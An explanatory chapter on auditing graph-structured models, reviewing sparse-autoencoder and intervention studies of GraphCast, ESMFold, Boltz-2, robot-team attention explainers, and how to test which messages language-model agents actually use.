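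## Do these audits work on large models and systems of agents?

A rule from a small network had 1,914 conditions, which is too many to read. Larger models make this problem worse because they have more values to inspect. More entities mean more edges or pairs, wider vectors mean more values for each edge or pair, and each extra layer computes another full set.

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's GNN for global weather forecasting, shows how fast the total grows. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and transfers it to a mesh of points covering the globe. The points exchange messages through 16 layers, and the model converts the result into a forecast for six hours later. Each node and each edge has a state of 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, give the numbers of nodes and edges, and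 the other columns follow from them:

| | Count | Numbers per layer | Numbers in 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 40,962 | 21 million | 336 million |
| Edges | 327,660 | 168 million | 2.7 billion |

These totals are for a single six-hour step, and a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. An auditor who spent one second on each of the 5.2 million messages in one step would need two months without a break. The difficulty comes from the size of the graph rather than the number of weights. GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as the tumour model GITIII-scale.

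Testing edges automatically also takes a lot of computation. Occlusion needs a separate run for every edge, so explaining one GraphCast output would take 327,660 runs. GraphSHAP-IQ, which computes exact Shapley interactions, saves work only when each node's neighbourhood is small, but in GraphCast every node can influence every other. GraphCast's mesh starts as an icosahedron with 12 corners. The designers split every face into four, six times over, and kept the edges from every stage. From any node, it takes at most six steps to reach one of the original corners, at most three more to reach any other original corner, and at most six from there to reach any destination. Any two nodes are therefore at most 15 steps apart, which is within the reach of GraphCast's 16 layers.

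### Rewriting a state as a few features

Reading the 512 components of a node's state one at a time doesn't work well either, because a single component can respond to unrelated things. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, built software for exploring the node states of a smaller version of GraphCast. The user selects a region, and the software finds the directions in which the states there vary most. In a region with a trough of low pressure, the main direction followed the troughs around the northern hemisphere. In a region with a sharp change in humidity, it followed humidity. Component 464 was among the six largest contributors to both directions.

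A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each state as a combination of a few of them. The version that MacMillan and Ouellette used has two steps:

α = TopK( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec α + b

Here v is a node's state, and α contains one activation for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and v̂ is the reconstructed state. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to bring v̂ close to v.

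A dictionary for states of two numbers might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If W_enc uses the same directions and b is zero, the state (3, 4) gives activations of 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the third and reconstructs the state exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For the state (3, 1), the activations are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the SAE keeps the first and reconstructs (3, 0). An auditor who reads only the active features would not see that the second component has been lost.

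MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather data at six-hour intervals, which gave 2.39 billion node states per layer. They concentrated on layer 8, in the middle of the model. Their main SAE had 4,096 features, up to 32 of which could be active at each node. Some features in a large dictionary never become active, so MacMillan and Ouellette added a training term that makes these features reconstruct part of the remaining error.

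### Weather features in GraphCast

Many of the features followed recognisable patterns, such as daytime in dry regions, tropical rain belts and rainforests. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it, but they acknowledge that they have only a correlation. Sea ice follows the seasons closely, so a feature that tracks cold polar air could produce the same curve. Comparing the same month in years with unusually large and small amounts of ice would help distinguish the two explanations.

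To check how much of this came from training, they fitted another SAE to a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so a cycle alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything. But the random model's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while many of the trained model's features followed the weather.

Other features of the trained model reflected the structure of the mesh. Nodes from the early stages of the mesh have more and longer edges, and some features distinguish them from their neighbours. An auditor shouldn't discard these features just because they don't describe the atmosphere, since they may accurately describe how the model treats different nodes.

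For tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette compared each feature with a dataset in which people had marked the storms. They scored the match with F1, which penalises false alarms as well as missed storms. The best feature scored 0.48, and the best single component of the node state scored 0.01, which they describe as essentially random. The feature is much more precise, but that description is too harsh, because a component could contain useful information about cyclones and still score 0.01. Only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone, so a detector that found 90% of those nodes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would score about 0.02.

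The advantage of SAEs also varied with the type of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single component scored 0.30, better than one of the trained SAEs. None of the SAEs had a good feature for atmospheric blocking, a pattern that slows the movement of weather systems.

### Turning a hurricane up and down

A feature that tracks cyclones might still have no effect on the forecast. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the activation of the cyclone feature while GraphCast was running. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so the new state was simply

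v_new = v + γ α_f w_f

where α_f is the feature's activation, w_f is its direction and γ sets the size of the change. If the activation is 10 and γ is 0.1, the state moves by 1 along the feature's direction. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes.

They applied this at layer 8 in every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021. Positive values of γ strengthened the storm, negative values weakened it, and larger changes had larger effects. At γ = 0.5 the storm grew out of control, but at the other settings it kept roughly the same path and died out over land. With moderate changes, the wind and pressure around the eye also stayed in the balance that physics requires. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers may have repaired an inconsistent state, in which case this balance would provide little information about the feature.

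The storm's strength changes steadily with γ, which is strong evidence that the model uses this direction. But the experiment had no control that moved the same nodes by the same distance in other directions, so it is hard to know how specific the effect is to this feature. Any disturbance at the centre of a hurricane might weaken it, though reversing an arbitrary disturbance is less likely to strengthen it.

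### Node states are not messages

All three GraphCast studies examine node states, but GraphCast's explicit relations are in its edges. For sender s and receiver r, each layer computes

message = MLP_edge( e_sr, v_s, v_r )

v_r′ = v_r + MLP_node( v_r, Σ messages )

where each MLP is a small neural network and e_sr is the state of the edge. Edge states also pass information from layer to layer. MacMillan and Ouellette left them out partly because storing them takes about ten times as much space, and they say that a fuller account would include them.

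The hurricane experiment therefore shows that a node feature affects the forecast, but not what activated the feature. The feature might become active because of the node's own starting state, messages from nearby nodes, or a message along one of the long edges. The experiment also doesn't show which messages carry the change outward after layer 8. An auditor could find out more by suppressing the messages from one side of the storm in a particular layer and then measuring the feature's activation. This would test groups of edges directly, without storing every edge state.

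The missing messages matter more given the results of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They followed 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 through all 16 layers. In each layer, they took the feature that best matched the cyclones' current positions and compared the same activations with the positions six hours later. The features generally matched the current positions at least as well as the later ones up to layer 7, but matched the later ones better from layer 8 onwards. Their match with the air pressure pattern shifted in the same way from layer 9.

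This fits a model that turns the current weather into a forecast layer by layer. A moving storm also reaches new mesh nodes, and between the first and last layers, a node can receive information from other nodes only through messages. The messages presumably contribute to the shift, but the study doesn't measure them.

Liu and colleagues also trained five SAEs from different random starting points at every layer, 80 in all. In layer 8, the best cyclone feature in each SAE scored between 0.345 and 0.512 for position. The SAE they analysed most closely had the highest score of the five and the largest gap between its best feature and the next. A researcher who trained only that SAE might conclude that GraphCast has one clear cyclone feature. In another of the five, the gap was only 0.027.

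They therefore looked at how information was spread over the whole dictionary. Each feature gets a share p_i of the total match with some property of the cyclones. The effective number of features is calculated like the effective rank that Kuskova and colleagues used for datasets:

N_eff = 1 / Σ p_i²

For the main dictionary, the effective number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity.

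The figure for intensity is probably inflated. The measure gives credit to any feature whose typical activation is closer to the storm's intensity than zero would be, after rescaling both. A feature with the same moderate activation in every cyclone could therefore get credit, even though it doesn't distinguish strong storms from weak ones.

Liu and colleagues made no interventions and state that their results "establish correspondence rather than use". The hurricane experiment tested whether the model uses one feature in one layer. Repeating it with the best feature from each of the five dictionaries would show whether the five directions have the same effect on a forecast.

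### Proteins: a vector for every pair

Models that predict protein structure keep a pair representation, with a vector for each pair of amino acids, so their explicit relations are harder to ignore. ESMFold first runs a protein's amino acids through ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Its folding trunk then uses 48 blocks to update a vector of 1,024 numbers for each amino acid and a vector of 128 numbers for each pair. A final part turns these vectors into a three-dimensional structure. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the pair vectors contain 553 million numbers over the 48 blocks, and doubling the protein's length quadruples that count.

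Early work examined the language model instead. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the version of ESM-2 that feeds ESMFold. They found a feature that tracked how strongly amino acids repel water. Changing it for one protein, myoglobin, increased the surface area exposed to water by 31.5%. Exposure also increased when ESMFold still received the correct amino acid sequence, so the internal change alone could alter the structure. But this experiment covers only the input to the trunk, so it doesn't show what the trunk does with pairs.

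Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, tackled the pairs in Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins bind to other molecules and how strongly. A complex with 512 tokens (mostly amino acids) has 262,144 pairs. Learning a separate dictionary for each would be impractical, so PairSAE describes tokens instead:

1. It lays out the pair representation as a table with one row per token. A singular value decomposition then finds the 64 patterns that account for most of the variation between rows, and gives each token a number for each pattern.
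2. It does the same for columns, because the vector for the pair (i, j) can differ from the one for (j, i).
3. It joins these 128 numbers to the token's own vector of 384, and encodes the result as a few active features from a dictionary of 16,384.
4. It uses the same features to reconstruct both the token vectors and the pair vectors.

The cost now grows with the number of tokens, but the method gives up much of what makes a pair representation interesting. It reconstructs the vector for a pair as

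ẑ_ij = D_row h_i + D_col h_j + b

where h_i and h_j are the features of the two tokens. The formula adds a part for i to a part for j and has no part for the combination.

PairSAE can't reconstruct which amino acids touch when A touches C and B touches D, but A doesn't touch D and B doesn't touch C. If one component of the pair representation is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, the values for A–C and B–D add up to 2, and those for A–D and B–C add up to 0. PairSAE's reconstruction always makes these two sums equal, so the closest it can get is 0.5 for all four pairs. The difference between the sums is the quantity that Khodagholi and Yousefi measured as the interaction between two modified strands. A token's features may record that it has partners, but what is specific to a pair stays in the reconstruction error, whose size Migliorini and colleagues don't report.

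The patterns in the first step are also hard to compare between complexes, because the decomposition computes them separately for each complex and leaves their signs arbitrary. So a value of 0.3 for the fifth pattern can mean something different in one complex than in another.

PairSAE's features nevertheless matched many known properties of proteins. For 29.1% of the annotated concepts, a feature from layer 33 had an F1 of at least 0.5. The individual components of a smaller ESM-2 model reached that score for 0.8% of the concepts. The two results come from different models as well as different methods, so the comparison can't show that the pairs helped. An ordinary SAE trained only on Boltz-2's token vectors would be a better baseline.

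Migliorini and colleagues also used the features to predict Boltz-2's own estimates of binding strength. A weighted sum of 291 features accounted for 53% of the variation in these estimates on new complexes. They ran Boltz-2 without its optional alignment of related sequences, which changed its estimates substantially, so the result may not carry over to the model with alignments. They also didn't remove any features to see whether the estimates changed. A feature can predict the model's output without contributing to it, for instance if it tracks molecular size and larger molecules happen to bind more strongly.

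### Removing pair features from ESMFold

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, found a simpler way to avoid a separate dictionary for every pair. They treated each pair's vector as a separate example and used one dictionary of 4,096 features for all pairs in a block, just as a GNN applies the same message function to every edge. The features can describe something specific to a pair, but an auditor still has to compute them for every pair in the protein. They trained these dictionaries at five of the 48 blocks, along with separate dictionaries for single amino acids.

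The pair features contain spatial information that is missing from the states of the language model, ESM-2. At the last block, the pair features accounted for 69% of the variation in the distance between amino acids, while a comparable prediction from ESM-2 did worse than guessing the average distance.

A harder test was to predict whether neighbouring strands in a protein sheet run in the same direction or in opposite directions. The distance between the strands is nearly the same in both cases, and distance alone predicted the direction with an AUC of only 0.511. The pair features reached 0.965, compared with 0.862 for ESM-2. The pair features therefore contain information beyond proximity, whereas the learned edges in AIM, the model of cloth and rope, may reflect only proximity.

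To find out whether ESMFold uses the features, Liu and colleagues first applied Integrated Gradients to estimate which features in one block affect which features in a later block. They then removed the earlier feature wherever it was active, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the later feature changed.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. One control changed the pair vectors by the same amount but not in a matched direction. In a space of 128 dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to any given one, so such a change will usually have little effect on the partner feature. A stricter control also pointed towards or away from the partner feature to the same degree as the real removal. The table gives the effect of removing a feature as a multiple of the effect of the control:

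| Effect measured | Control | Amino acid features | Pair features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the partner feature | Same size | 56.6 | 31.7 |
| Change in the partner feature | Same size and alignment | 1.42 | 1.64 |
| Change in predicted geometry | Same size and alignment | 3.70 | 1.81 |

Removing a pair feature appears to have 32 times the effect of an arbitrary change, which is the weak control. With the stricter control, the ratio falls to 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.58 to 1.70), so most of the apparent effect comes from pushing the state in a direction that the partner feature responds to. The remaining difference is still reliable, and the real removal had the larger effect in 88% of 1,129 cases. The hurricane experiment had neither control.

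The last row, the change in ESMFold's predicted distances, is the most direct evidence that pair features affect the output. Removing a pair feature changed the predicted geometry 1.81 times as much as the matched control. But the control matches the removal's alignment with the partner feature, not with the geometry, so this comparison is less strict than the one for partner features. Liu and colleagues also give no confidence interval for the 1.81.

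A ratio doesn't show how far the structure moved, because 1.81 times a negligible shift in the control's predicted distances would also be negligible. Liu and colleagues report that removing any single feature leaves the predicted fold consistent, and they conclude that influence on the output is spread across many features. So the test supports the claim that the model uses these features, but not that any one of them is necessary for the fold. The features also came from links already selected using Integrated Gradients, so the ratios may not apply to the rest of the dictionary.

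The ablation doesn't establish what the features mean either. A language model wrote each feature's label from a summary of where the feature was active. If it labeled a feature "strand pairing", removing that feature could alter the geometry even if the label were wrong. A test of the label would check whether the removal disturbs paired strands more than it disturbs helices. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test without removing features. Features with labels about strands predicted strand pairing better than features with labels about helices did, and the reverse was true for contacts within a helix. This is good evidence that the labels describe what the features track.

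They also checked whether the links between features agree with known biochemistry, and found support for 79% of the links between pair features. The check looks for keywords in the labels, such as "turn" for the amino acid glycine. It measures how plausible the links are, and the 79% is hard to judge without a figure for randomly matched features. Even a faithful account of the links would describe how ESMFold's 48 blocks compute a structure, which need not match the physical process by which real proteins fold.

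### Teams of robots

In a system of agents, the edges can be actual communication channels. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tests explainers on simulated teams of three to five robots. Each robot encodes what it observes as a vector. For each robot, a single GATv2 attention layer combines its own vector with its teammates' vectors, and another network chooses its action. In the first task, the robots have to reach their goals without colliding, although they can't sense one another. In the second, they move in formation through a narrow gap, and in the third, they search for a landmark that two of them must reach together.

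Kailas and colleagues compared GraphMask, GNNExplainer and the attention weights. They scored each method by subtracting fid₋ from fid₊, so a high score means the selected channels are necessary and sufficient for the robots' actions. GNNExplainer usually scored highest, followed by the attention weights and then GraphMask. The researchers attribute GraphMask's low score to its all-or-nothing selection of channels.

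They then trained new teams with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights:

H(α) = −Σ_j α_ij log α_ij

Equal weights on two robots have an entropy of 0.69, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and a single weight of 1 has an entropy of zero. The penalty therefore pushes each robot to concentrate its attention on a few others. In these teams, the attention weights overtook GNNExplainer and gave the best explanations on all three tasks. GNNExplainer's results were mixed, and GraphMask's overall score hardly changed.

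The new ranking is what one would expect from sparse attention. If a robot gives one teammate a weight of 1, no other message reaches it, so the weights show exactly which channel the layer uses. This makes the new network's weights more faithful, but the original team's weights are no better as an explanation than before, and the new team may coordinate differently.

Kailas and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement, but it is weaker than the experiments. They measure the distance between the explanation and the rest of the graph as Σ|2α_ij − 1|, and argue that lower entropy increases it. This holds at the extremes, but not in between. For a robot with five channels, equal weights of 0.2 give a distance of 3. Weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 have much lower entropy but give the same distance.

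Kailas and colleagues report that the penalty had little effect on how well the teams performed, but their figures vary too much between runs to rule out a moderate drop. With four robots, for example, the average time to find the landmark rose from 95 steps to 135, with standard deviations above 100 in both cases. The attention weights' advantage over GNNExplainer also shrank when the researchers moved trained teams to larger groups, and it shrank more the further the group was from the size used in training.

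Each of these explanations covers a single time step. If robot A's message makes robot B turn left, B will observe something different at the next step and send different messages to the others. A could therefore influence robot C through B's movement, even if the channel from A to C had a low score at the first step. To measure this indirect influence, an auditor would have to change A's message and let the simulation continue.

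### Agents that write to one another

Language-model agents can also form a communication graph, in which an edge means that one agent can send text to another. The robot experiments didn't include such agents, so their ranking of explainers is not evidence about language-model agents. The text messages are easier to read than a vector of 512 numbers, which makes them more plausible as explanations but not more faithful.

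Reading a message between agents doesn't show whether the receiver used it. Suppose a research agent tells an analyst agent that sales rose by 12%, and the analyst's report gives the same figure. The analyst may have taken it from the message, found it in a document or received it from a third agent. To test whether the analyst used the message, an auditor can change the figure in it to 17%, keep everything else the same and run the analyst again. If the report now gives 17%, the analyst used the message. If it still gives 12%, another source was enough to produce that figure.

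A message can also influence the report without being mentioned in it. A warning about unreliable data, for example, might lead the analyst to leave out a whole section. Asking the analyst which messages it relied on doesn't solve the problem, because its answer is another output of the same network and may not describe how the network produced the report.

Removing messages between agents raises the same difficulties as removing edges from a GNN. The result can depend on whether the auditor deletes a message or replaces it, and deleting one of two identical warnings may change nothing. An agent that expects a reply might also stop working when none arrives, which would make the link look important whatever the message contained.

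Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a single rerun without a message is little evidence of that message's effect. If a team succeeds in 60% of runs with a message and 40% without it, ten runs of each kind give a difference with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point effect. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 7 points. Testing every message in a long exchange could therefore take a great deal of computation.

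To trace a failure to one agent, an auditor must also choose how to assign responsibility. For example, a planning agent might ask for the wrong feature, a coding agent might build it correctly, and a reviewing agent might approve it. Either correcting the plan or having the reviewer catch the mistake would have prevented the failure. The intervention test therefore identifies both the planner and the reviewer, while looking for the first visible error identifies only the planner. To test the planner's influence, the auditor has to rerun the coder and the reviewer with the corrected plan. If the auditor replays the coder's old messages instead, the failure remains and the planner seems to have had no influence.
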